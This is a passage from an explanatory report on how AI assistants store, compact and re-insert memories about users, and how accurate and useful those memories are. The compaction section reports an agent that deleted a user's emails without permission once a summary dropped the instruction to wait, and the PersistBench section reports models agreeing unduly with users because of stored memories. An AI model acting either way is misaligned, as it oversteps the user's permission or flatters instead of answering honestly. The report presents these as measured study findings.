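In the smaller of the two models, Jumle also blocked the answer's attention to particular words. Blocking "dog" had no effect, but blocking the name removed 0.59 of the benefit of having the fact in context, and only in the last five layers. According to Jumle, the rest of the information reaches the answer through other words that have picked it up. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) adds that late layers can copy a name from the prompt only if they also attend to the words around it.

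The experiment covered seven facts in two small models, with about 1.5 billion and 2 billion weights, so it may not generalize to the large models behind commercial assistants. The experiment was also about the dog, not the user. Nobody looked for a token, such as "I" or "my", where the network might collect facts about the user.

Still, if facts about the user work in the same way, the network's information about her is spread across the places in the chat where she gave it. Her dog's name is in one place and her son's allergy in another, and each reply draws on whichever is relevant to the question. This is compatible with the probes that read a user's age group from a single token, because age can affect the wording of almost any reply, while the dog's name is useful in only a few. Jumle argues that attention recomputes the effect of a stated fact for each question, which makes a fact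 hard to store as one fixed vector.

### After the last message

When the network finishes a reply, its activations are gone, except for the keys and values that the provider keeps in the KV cache. The cache contains what a lookback needs to find "Pepper", and it stays on a server for a while after the user's last message.

How long a provider keeps cached data depends on how much it expects to save by doing so. On its newer models, OpenAI lets developers pay twice as much for the initial write to keep the data for at least 12 hours instead of the default half hour. On many older models, the data usually expires after five to ten minutes without use, and always within an hour, unless a longer setting applies.

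A user who has stopped typing may be thinking or may have left, which makes it hard for providers to decide when to delete a chat's cache. In *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of different waiting times in recorded traffic, including consumer chats with Alibaba's Qwen models. Deleting a chat's cache after one idle minute would keep only 22% of the reuse possible within those chats. Waiting five minutes would keep 73%, but finished chats would then account for 51% of the storage used over time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the app should signal to the storage system when a chat has ended, because the part of the cache that belongs only to that session is then no longer useful.

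The cached parts that stay useful across sessions are mostly shared material, such as standing instructions and templates. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025), a study of traffic at a large cloud provider, found that single-turn requests accounted for 97% of cache reuse among business customers. These requests have no earlier conversation to draw on, so the reuse must come from openings that many requests share.

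The user loses very little when the cache expires, because the network recomputes the keys and values from the transcript if she reopens the old chat, even a month later. Attention can then find "Pepper" as before. But a new chat doesn't contain the sentence about the dog, so there is no key for the question to match.

### When a summary replaces the early turns

She can also lose the sentence without leaving the chat. When a conversation gets close to the limit of the context window, many assistants replace its early part with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* describes compaction for paying Claude users who have code execution turned on. Anthropic keeps the full history so that Claude can still refer to it.

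*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. When the chat passes a set length, the software sends the whole history to the language model with a fixed instruction to summarize it. Gemini CLI, a similar tool from Google, asks for a summary with a set structure. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, compaction starts when

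$$\ell(H^t) \geq \alpha L_{\max}$$

where $\ell(H^t)$ is the length of the history after turn $t$, $L_{\max}$ is the model's limit, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the limit at which the software acts. The summary $\hat{H}^t = C(H^t)$ then takes the place of $H^t$. The network computes new keys and values for the summary. Unless the software fetches the original text, a question about the dog can only find what the summary says about it.

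From then on, even within the user's first conversation, the network works partly from a written record of her that an earlier model call produced. This record can leave things out. Wang and colleagues asked an agent (a model that can act through software tools) to suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards a message that amounted to "continue" led it to delete emails without permission in 30 of them.

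The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing and in 2 of the 25 where it remained. The loss of the instruction explains most of the harm but perhaps not all of it, because 13 sessions still went wrong when the user repeated the instruction after compaction. The sessions are not fully independent, since they come from 20 random starts with five follow-up messages each.

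In a larger test, the researchers inserted instructions and preferences of this kind into long histories. The summarizing methods kept 17% of them on average. Keeping only the last five turns preserved practically none, as expected when the instruction comes first. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material and the prompt.

The chat part of this test is probably harsher than ordinary use. Each history combined about 128 unrelated conversations, with little to indicate that a preference from the first still applied in the last. But combining conversations doesn't explain all of the loss, since no method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks. Length also matters a great deal. In one of the settings, the better methods kept around 90% when the history had only 10,000 tokens.

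*You don't need long context* (2026) points out that when a conversation is compacted repeatedly, a summary of a summary loses more than the first one did, and Codex warns its users that several compactions can make the model less accurate. According to the paper, a system can instead keep the history outside the context window and search it when needed.

Wang and colleagues tried a more selective remedy, in which a separate program picks out the user's standing instructions, keeps them in their own list and adds the list to each summary. This raised retention above 90% in all three of their main settings. The list is in effect a small memory store for one chat, with no mechanism for carrying it into the next.

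## How deployed assistants write, store and re-insert user memories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all given their assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) a memory store and since redesigned it. The designs differ mainly in when the software writes notes, whether it rewrites them later, and how much of the store it puts into a new chat.

### From a remark to a prompt

When the user says on Monday that she has stopped eating meat, the note-writing process has to evaluate the remark before she asks her question on Friday. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that some assistants write notes at every turn and others at the end of a session.

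Notes soon pile up, overlap and contradict each other. Many systems therefore have a consolidation step, which merges duplicates, rewrites notes that have gone out of date and drops others. Memory synthesis is a background process that does this by going back over past conversations. If $H$ is the latest conversation, $W$ is the step that picks out and writes notes, and $S$ is consolidation, the new store is

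$$\mathcal{M}_u^{\text{new}} = S(\mathcal{M}_u, W(H))$$

On Friday, the software can put the whole store in front of her question $q$, or only a selection from it, $R(q, \mathcal{M}_u)$:

$$p = [\mathcal{M}_u \parallel q] \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = [R(q, \mathcal{M}_u) \parallel q]$$

Inserting the whole store is simple and can't leave out a relevant note. But it puts every note in the prompt for every question, and it only works while the store is short.

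A selection lets the store grow, but then something has to choose. One common method turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then keeps the notes whose vectors are close enough to the question's:

$$R(q, \mathcal{M}_u) = \{\, m \in \mathcal{M}_u : \cos(e(m), e(q)) \geq \tau \,\}$$

Here $e$ produces the embedding and $\tau$ is a threshold. A note about meat and a request for a dinner plan are both about food, so they will probably match. If she asks for help planning a hiking trip in Argentina, the note matters just as much but has less in common with her request. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this method and another in which a second language model picks the notes. With both, stricter selection kept out irrelevant notes but also excluded useful ones.

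Pulipaka and colleagues say that commercial assistants usually insert all of a user's stored memories into the model's context. Their evidence is mostly prompts that users got the assistants to print in 2025, and the companies have since changed their designs.

### ChatGPT's saved memories

According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users on February 13, 2024, launched it in April, and had extended it to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users by September.

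In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, published the day after the test began, software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) explained how the feature worked. He had asked ChatGPT to print the instructions that come before the user's first message. These instructions described a tool called "bio". When the model sent a message to this tool, the software saved the message and showed it to the model in later conversations, under the heading "model set context". The model answering the user therefore also chose what to save and wrote the note. Each note was a dated sentence, such as one saying that the user lives in Seattle.

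OpenAI said at the time that users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. In one of its examples, a parent mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. Two years later, OpenAI wrote in *Dreaming* that saved memories had relied on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and that they tended to go stale.

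So a passing remark on Monday about giving up meat could easily have produced no note. If it did, the note would have stayed the same until somebody changed it, even if her diet changed.

### The profile of April 2025

On April 10, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a second source of memory called "chat history", which OpenAI described as insights gathered from the user's past chats. Paying users got it first. In June, free users got a lighter version that drew on recent conversations. OpenAI now describes the April release as the first version of "dreaming", its name for memory synthesis.

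OpenAI's announcement did not describe what the synthesized record looked like, so outsiders tried to find out by questioning the model. In Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported six blocks of text about the user in the prompt:

- The saved memories came first, as before.
- A list of assumed preferences about replies had 15 entries on his main account, for example that he liked structured formats.
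- Eight notes summarized topics from his past conversations, some of them from 2023.
- Fourteen "insights" gave facts such as his name, his city and his work in computer security.
- A log covered about 40 recent chats. It had a time, a short title and everything he had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies.
- Up to 17 items of metadata covered things like his device, the age of his account and the average length of his messages.

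Many of the entries carried a confidence label, which was "high" every time he looked.

A model can make things up when it prints its own prompt. When Rehberger had ChatGPT do this, it sometimes moved notes from one block to another, and it once reported three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. But he got similar results on two accounts and concluded that his description was probably close to the truth.

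Willison (2025) then tried it on his own account. He reports in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* that the result included his phone model, the age of his account in weeks and a fondness for pelicans. His prompt asked for four of the blocks by name, so it's no surprise that his blocks had the same headings as Rehberger's. The contents are better evidence than the headings, because a model with no record of him would be unlikely to produce them.

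ChatGPT also revealed part of the record without being asked. Willison uploaded a photo of a dog and asked for a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume and a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives, though he hadn't mentioned the town in that chat. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned the town before.

Rehberger also tested whether ChatGPT searches old chats when it answers a question. He asked about three specific conversations from about a year earlier, and ChatGPT had no information about any of them. Three failures are weak evidence, but they fit his other findings. Willison had guessed that ChatGPT searched the history for each question, but he changed his mind after reading Rehberger's work.

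If the two of them were right, ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 still used the first formula, $p = [\mathcal{M}_u \parallel q]$, with a much larger $\mathcal{M}_u$. Users could read and delete the saved memories in the settings, but not the rest of $\mathcal{M}_u$, which was Willison's main complaint. But he could switch the whole feature off, or archive a conversation to keep it out of the profile.

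### The design of June 2026

*ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) described OpenAI's current memory architecture on June 4, 2026, the day OpenAI announced it. The architecture relies mainly on background synthesis. OpenAI says the earlier version of this synthesis only supplemented saved memories and was never good enough to stand alone.

The process draws on many conversations and rewrites the record as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that she went there in July 2026. In a list of saved sentences, each sentence stays the same until someone edits it. OpenAI reports that the new design did better than the older ones in its own tests of recall, following preferences and keeping up with time. It also says it cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a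 fifth, which made it practical to offer them the feature.

The most visible change is a readable summary of the user's work, hobbies, travel and so on, which she can correct. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit details that are less relevant or that come from sources not shown individually. The summary is therefore distinct from at least two other texts, the material the system can draw on and what it puts into the prompt for a given reply. The user can read the whole summary, but OpenAI doesn't claim that it matches either of these.

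The current design also seems to insert only selected details about the user. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the answer. Depending on the plan and region, it can look in past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance the user writes), uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. This seems closer to $R(q, \mathcal{M}_u)$ than to the design Rehberger described. ChatGPT can also use the selected details in a web search, so a stored diet might narrow a search for restaurants before any results reach the network.

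OpenAI's announcement leaves out how often the synthesis runs, what the full record looks like and how much of it reaches the prompt. The 2025 findings aren't a reliable guide to these details, because they describe the previous architecture. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the older list of saved memories. In *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything a user wants ChatGPT always to keep in mind, because ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail from past chats.

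### Claude

Anthropic started by letting Claude search a user's old chats, a feature it began to roll out in mid-August 2025, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers AI products, found that Claude began every conversation without a stored profile and searched the original transcripts only when the user called for it. Willison (2026), in *llm-memory*, a collection of his blog posts, confirmed part of this by asking Claude to list its tools. They included one that searched past conversations by content and another that fetched recent ones. Users could see each search in the chat as it happened.

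This design stores no notes that could be wrong or out of date. But if the user had only asked for a dinner plan on Friday, Claude would probably have given her one with meat, because nothing in the request would have referred to an earlier chat. She would have had to ask what she had told Claude about her diet.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* announced a stored memory as well, at first for business customers. This was much closer to ChatGPT's approach. A background process summarized the user's chats every 24 hours, and the summary went into each new conversation outside a project (a workspace for related chats). So if the user mentioned her diet on Monday evening, it might be missing from a new chat an hour later, unless she had told Claude directly to remember it.

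Anthropic has since largely replaced the daily summary. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a set of short files, one for each topic, that Claude adds to during the chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can use the new date in the next conversation. By late August 2026, Anthropic had moved most users to this system. It gave them until September 9 to export their old memory and paste back anything that had gone missing. Only a small number of business customers still use the daily summary.

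OpenAI moved from notes written during the chat to background synthesis, and Anthropic did the reverse. Notes written during a chat are available immediately, but the model has to judge a remark's importance from that conversation alone. A background process can detect patterns across chats, such as a user asking for meatless recipes in six of them without saying why. OpenAI's tests compared only its own successive designs, so they don't show which company made the better choice.

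Claude can still search old chats on paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The search uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant text and adds it to the model's input. It can therefore find remarks that were never saved as notes. Neither the announcement nor the help page specifies whether all the topic files go into every new chat or only the relevant ones.

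Anthropic is more explicit about what Claude may save. By default, Claude doesn't save information about topics such as health, race, religious beliefs or politics. Users can allow this, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves such information. Even with permission, Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status.

This could affect Monday's remark. Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as its example of something that needs the sensitive setting. "I've stopped eating meat" might count as an ordinary preference, while "my doctor told me to stop eating meat" might count as health information, although both should affect Friday's dinner in the same way.

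### Gemini

Google at first let users save facts for Gemini by hand, and they still can. A user can type a fact into a settings page or ask Gemini to remember it during a chat (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). In August 2025, Google added a setting that lets Gemini learn from past conversations and remember "key details and preferences" the user has shared (Google, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*). The setting is on by default, 9to5Google (2025) reported.

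In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use a user's Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and search history as well as her chats. Connecting the apps was optional, and the feature was at first available only to paying users in the United States.

There is too much of this material to insert all of it. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* calls this the "context packing problem" and describes an engine that retrieves personal data for the model. According to Google, Gemini determines whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the prompt. Android Authority (2026) reported that Gemini brings in only the most relevant information when needed. A later update extended chat memories and some connected apps to Gemini Live, the spoken version. According to Android Authority, 9to5Google spotted the update on a Google support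 page that had apparently changed after May 23.

Much of this record exists before the user says anything to Gemini. Even if she had never mentioned her diet, an emailed receipt from a vegetarian cooking course might influence Friday's plan. The system would not have had to decide on Monday whether to save the fact, so the difficulty would lie entirely in finding the receipt and interpreting it.

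Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* acknowledges that Gemini can draw wrong conclusions about a user. For example, it might infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that a user loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son. Google suggests telling Gemini when it's wrong.

### Records of inferences and their evidence

When a system infers something the user never stated, as in the golf example, it can store the evidence with the conclusion. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) proposes a system that monitors what someone does on a computer. It stores observations, which are factual records such as screenshots, notifications and file changes, along with propositions, which are statements about the user inferred from those observations, each with a confidence score.

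If a user repeatedly searches for hiking trails in Colorado and visits shops for outdoor equipment, the system might infer with high confidence that she likes the outdoors and is interested in hiking in Colorado. If a wedding invitation from a friend appears on her screen, the system assigns a confidence of 1.0 to the proposition that the friend has invited her to a wedding, since this takes hardly any guesswork. An observation can support several propositions, each of which may also draw on other observations.

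In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built this kind of record into Coco, a research prototype of a desktop assistant that offers help without being asked. A model running on the user's machine uses screenshots to write short texts about what she is doing and what she probably wants. From time to time, it infers propositions from these texts and links each proposition to the texts that support it.

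When Coco infers a new proposition, it first looks up the most similar existing ones. It then either adds the new one or revises an old one and updates the links. To choose what goes into the model's next input, it combines the newest texts with the propositions closest in meaning to the latest one:

$$h_t = \text{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t, t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the text written at time $t$ and $h_t$ is the selected context. This works like $R$, except that it uses what the user is doing instead of a question. If Coco decides to help, a second agent receives $h_t$ and can also search the rest of the record.

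In a week-long study with ten people, a score for how well Coco timed its offers of help rose from 0.199 to 0.515, where 1 is perfect. Coco was also learning from how users reacted to its offers, so the result doesn't show that the propositions were accurate or that they caused the improvement.

A list of what the user said is easier to check than propositions inferred from it. A note that she told the assistant she had stopped eating meat is correct if she said so, whereas a proposition such as "the user is probably vegetarian" might be wrong even if every observation behind it is accurate. However, a proposition can cover things she never thought to mention, and its links to the observations let someone check why it was stored. If she deletes the only evidence for it, software could use the links to find and remove it too.

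ChatGPT's 2025 user profiles contained inferences with confidence labels and sometimes listed the months when a topic had come up, but the entries that Rehberger and Willison published had no links to particular chats.

Links don't solve the golf problem either. The hundreds of photos all have the same cause, so a system that counts each one as separate evidence will only become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

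### What users can see and change

Claude's current memory is the easiest of the three to inspect. Users can open, edit or delete each topic file, and a correction applies to every later conversation. ChatGPT users can correct the summary, edit or delete saved memories, and open a list of sources below a reply, though OpenAI warns that this list may not show everything that shaped the reply. Google says Gemini will try to mention or explain the connected information it used, and that users can ask if it doesn't.

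Deleting a remembered fact is harder than reading it, because the fact can be stored in several places. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but doesn't delete the original. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

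Gemini has a similar problem. According to Google, a user has to delete the chats that contain the information and also disconnect the app it came from. If she does only one of these, Gemini may still find the information in the remaining chats or app.

Before Claude's redesign, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the daily summary within 24 hours. The current system's notes don't depend on the old chats, so they remain when the user deletes a conversation, and she has to delete them separately.

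All three assistants let a user make exceptions for a single chat, but they separate reading and writing in different ways.

| Setting | Can this chat use earlier information about her? | Can later chats use this one? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | She chooses before it starts | No, unless she saves the chat |
| ChatGPT, locked chat | Yes | Not the messages she sends while it is locked |
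| Claude, memory off for one chat | No | Not through stored notes, but a search of past chats can find it |
| Gemini, Personal Intelligence off for one chat | No | Yes |

The last row could surprise someone who turns personalization off before asking about something private. The setting keeps past information about her out of the chat, but the chat can still influence later ones. Google tells users who don't want to save a chat to their account to use a temporary chat. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use a limited amount of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

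Because the stores are mostly text, a user can also move hers from one company to another. Anthropic's import feature, which Willison quoted in March 2026, is a prompt that the user pastes into her old assistant to request a list of everything it has stored about her, word for word where possible. She then gives the list to Claude. A model generates the list, so it could contain the same sort of errors that Rehberger found, and it would be sensible to read it before pasting it in.

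### How often Monday's remark reaches Friday

A calculation with invented numbers shows how losses add up along the way. Suppose that the chance of writing a note about Monday's remark is 0.8. If the note exists, it survives consolidation with probability 0.9. If it survives, the software retrieves it on Friday with probability 0.85, and if the network receives it, the network uses it with probability 0.8. The chance that the remark shapes Friday's reply through this route is then

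$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.8 \approx 0.49$$

Every step works at least four times out of five, but the whole sequence fails slightly more often than it succeeds.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. Without that assumption, multiplying four rates measured separately, each over a different set of remarks, could give the wrong result. The steps are probably not independent in practice, because a clear statement is easier to save, keep, find and apply than a vague one.

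Suppose that half of all remarks are clear, with rates of 0.95, 1, 0.95 and 0.9, and half are vague, with rates of 0.65, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7. The average at each step is the same as before, but clear remarks get through 81% of the time and vague ones 27%, for an average of 54%. Treating the steps as independent gives too low a figure here, and it doesn't show how much the result depends on how she phrased the remark.

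Suppose the software instead inserts the whole store, so retrieval can't fail. If the network still uses the note 80% of the time when it comes with all the others, the original 49% rises to 58%. If the extra notes cut that rate below 68%, retrieval would have worked better for her.

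## How accurate stored memories are, and how they change replies

Even if the note about Monday's remark reaches Friday's chat, it may be inaccurate, and an accurate note can still make the reply worse. Researchers need real memory stores to check whether notes are accurate, but only the companies and their users have them. When researchers study how notes affect replies, they mostly invent the users, because they then know what a good reply would look like.

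### What ChatGPT saved about real users

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied such copies donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT's "bio" tool left a fixed phrase in the log whenever it saved a memory, so the researchers searched for that phrase to find each memory and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

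To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each memory, the researchers searched the user's message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 of the messages (4%) contained such a request, so the paper attributes the other 96% of memories to ChatGPT's own initiative. The search probably missed some requests, because the search terms that the paper lists are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But it would have to have missed a great many to overturn the finding that ChatGPT initiated most memories. That finding fits poorly with OpenAI's later remark that saved memories relied on strong cues such as an explicit instruction.

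The team had GPT-4o sort the memories by content, and it classed 28% as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it and 7% as containing data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often about health. About a third of the participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. These figures are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' labels only 74% of the time on a sample of 100. The paper also classes 52% of the memories as psychological. Nearly three quarters of those record "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, so many are less intimate than the word "psychological" suggests.

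The paper's headline accuracy figure, that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, measures shared words. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's whole history, including earlier memories. Common words nearly always turn up in a history that long, so the figure is weak evidence that a memory is true. The overlap with just the message that triggered the memory was 47%.

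A more useful check used GPT-4o to judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Some of the low ratings were GPT-4o's errors, because it couldn't see files that the users had uploaded. Others reflected real mistakes in the memories. For example, when someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is likely but not what the person said.

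The 65 people had about 32 memories each, so with an error rate of 9%, a typical user would have had about three memories without good support.

The study starts from the memories that ChatGPT wrote, so it can't show how many remarks ChatGPT should have saved but didn't. Dash and colleagues also trained open models to imitate how ChatGPT writes memories, then ran them on nearly all of the test messages, including those from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The models' memories contained a lot that ChatGPT's did not (0.46 on a scale where 0 means nothing new), while ChatGPT's contained little that theirs did not (0.1). This suggests that ChatGPT may have missed some useful remarks, though much of the extra material may not have been worth keeping. The study also covers only the list of saved memories, not the profile that ChatGPT now builds in the background.

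### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI has tested that newer design against its predecessors on three kinds of question. The first needs a fact from an earlier chat. For example, a user asks what she'd have to buy to use automatic flash with "my underwater photography setup", and the reply should use the camera and flashes she has already described. The second needs a preference, as when a vegetarian asks for help with meal prep. In the third, the right answer depends on how much time has passed, so a user who is back from Singapore and wants takeout tonight should not get restaurants there.

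The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 design to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in June 2026. The score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, though the article doesn't specify the year of the lower score. The score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

These gains are large, but they are OpenAI's own figures, and no one outside the company seems to have checked them so far. OpenAI's announcement includes sample prompts but not the full set of questions or the scoring rules. OpenAI also doesn't say whether all three designs ran with the same language model, so a better model could account for part of the improvement. Even if the figures are accurate, about one reply in four still fails when the answer depends on the passage of time.

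All three tests mainly measure whether ChatGPT uses a memory when it would help. They aren't designed to detect memories used where they don't belong.

### The full history or a set of notes

Instead of storing notes, a developer could put every old chat into the context window. This is expensive, and eventually the chats no longer fit, but it provides a baseline for measuring memory systems.

*PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with ten simulated users. Each user has about 80 past sessions with an assistant, totaling about 34,000 tokens, on topics from films to flights. The users rarely state their preferences directly. In one chat, a user asks for the week's biggest conference, learns that it will draw more than 10,000 people, and says something low-key might be better.

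Each test item pairs a later request that doesn't mention the preference with eight possible replies. The replies cover every combination of three properties: whether the reply does the task, whether it respects the user's preferences, and whether it commits to an answer. People who could read the relevant chats picked the one reply that does all three 97.75% of the time.

The fairest comparison uses the same model throughout. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini chose correctly when given different versions of the user's past. Some questions draw on one topic and others on several.

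| What GPT-4o-mini received | Tokens of history (one-topic questions) | Accuracy, one topic | Accuracy, several topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 34,079 | 0.780 | 0.707 |
| MemOS | 709 | 0.811 | 0.732 |
| Memobase | 1,033 | 0.733 | 0.694 |
| EverMemOS | 3,231 | 0.728 | 0.713 |
| Search results from the old chats | 929 | 0.702 | 0.682 |
| Mem0 | 340 | 0.686 | 0.650 |
| LightMem | 297 | 0.657 | 0.605 |
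| Supermemory | 94 | 0.655 | 0.656 |

Most of the memory systems did worse than the full history. MemOS did slightly better with 2% of the tokens, though this result is less convincing because some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes MemOS. Using a better model made more difference than any memory system. With the full history, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.882 on one topic and 0.955 on several. The team didn't try the memory systems with Kimi, so the results don't show whether notes would help or hurt a model that can already read the whole history well.

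Choosing from a list is also easier than writing a reply. In a second test, a simulated user who knows the true preferences reads the assistant's reply and objects if it ignores one. With MemOS, the first reply was good enough 55% of the time on one topic and 31% on several. Liu and colleagues did not run this test with the full history, so we can't compare the two on written replies, which are what users actually get.

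The memory systems also got worse as more unrelated sessions followed the relevant ones. Models given the full history often still did well with the extra sessions when a question concerned one topic, but most did worse when they had to combine several topics. For the harder questions, most of the memory systems did worse when the researchers doubled the number of retrieved items from 10 to 20.

A history of 34,000 tokens is short by current standards. LongMemEval, a benchmark from 2024, uses histories of 115,000 to over 1.5 million tokens, the longest of which don't fit into a context window of a million tokens. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed how memory systems fail on four benchmarks, including LongMemEval and PersonaMem, which tests preferences over many sessions. In 47% to 66% of all cases, the system failed to retrieve the evidence and the answer was wrong.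 It was much less common for the model to have the evidence and still answer incorrectly.

On these benchmarks, a memory system's main weakness is finding the right note. A model given the full history always has the evidence, though it can still overlook it. But most of the questions are written as if a model that has the right memory should simply use it, which is a poor assumption when the user has changed her mind.

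### When a preference has changed

*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) uses a test that distinguishes between kinds of memory error. The model finishes a message that the user is writing to a colleague, using a few dated notes. In one example, a note gives 16C as the new room for the regular meeting with Alex Rivera. If an older note gives a different room, the completion may contain the current room, the old one, both, or a room from a note about somebody else. The judge records which of these occurs. A plain accuracy score would count most of them as the same mistake, although an old room suggests a problem with dates and another person's room suggests a problem with names. In one version, the prompt also includes an instruction to use the most recent value when two notes disagree.

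The full history contains both statements, so the model has to prefer the later one. In a memory store, consolidation may already have replaced the old note, which makes Friday's task easy. If it hasn't, a search may return the old note but not the new one, and the model can't tell that anything has changed.

Memory systems often seem to miss some of the memories relevant to a question. *EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that need several linked memories, such as a preference and its later reversal. Three popular systems, MemoryBank, LightMem and Supermemory, failed to retrieve all the relevant memories in 58% to 62% of cases. Four of the five systems tested answered more accurately when they retrieved all of them.

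Even when the model had all the relevant memories, it got only 50.5% of the answers right on average. Telling it to reconsider the memories before answering lowered this to 48.9%. So the earlier finding that most errors are failures of retrieval doesn't carry over to changed preferences.

The change can also be indirect. If a user says she has moved from Leeds to York, the notes about her gym and commute are probably out of date too, even though she mentioned neither. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases with 400 scenarios and contexts of up to 150,000 tokens. Models had difficulty recognizing that a change in one part of a user's life should invalidate related memories. The team's prototype tries to revise the related notes when it writes the new one, so that less depends on the model's judgment later.

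Some notes seem to contradict each other because they apply in different situations, not because the user has changed. If a user eats meat only when she travels, a note that she eats meat and a note that she doesn't can both be true, and neither should replace the other. *MemConflict* (2026) tests memory systems on these conditional conflicts separately from conflicts that arise over time.

### Memories that turn up where they don't belong

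A stored memory can be accurate and up to date and still make a reply worse. For example, someone who asks about a rash probably doesn't want the answer to mention the degree she never finished. PersistBench, a benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, tests whether models bring up irrelevant memories like this, and whether a memory makes them agree with the user when they shouldn't.

PersistBench has 500 test items. Each has a question and 4 to 16 memories about an invented user, which go into the model's instructions as in a real product. In 200 items, the memories come partly from other areas of life and have no bearing on the question. In another 200, they contain a belief or trait of the user that shouldn't affect the answer. The last 100 are a control, in which the model needs the memories to answer well. Without the control, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring its memories.

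For the first two groups, a second model rates each reply from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a failure. The table shows results for some of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Irrelevant memory intrudes | Memory causes undue agreement | Useful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
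| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary chats, because the team used a search program that varied the memories and questions and kept the combinations that made three models fail most. The team then checked those combinations on three more models. Pulipaka and colleagues write that the items on undue agreement approximate the risk in real use, but this is hard to accept when the search favored items that caused failures.

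The scoring also raises the first two columns. Each model answers three times, and one bad reply is enough for the item to count as a failure. If a single reply to an item fails with probability $p$, the item fails with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^3$$

If a model fails on 53% of the items, its average failure rate for a single reply must be between 22% and 53%. The rate is 22% if all items are equally hard, and it approaches 53% if the model always fails on some items and never on the rest. For a model at the median for undue agreement, the same calculation gives at least 72%, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the problem there.

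The memories themselves cause the failures. When the team swapped memories at random between items, the intrusion rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of its original level. Undue agreement fell substantially when the models had no memories. Failures were about as common in longer conversations as in single questions. Memories about education intruded on health questions at a rate of 61%, the highest of any pairing.

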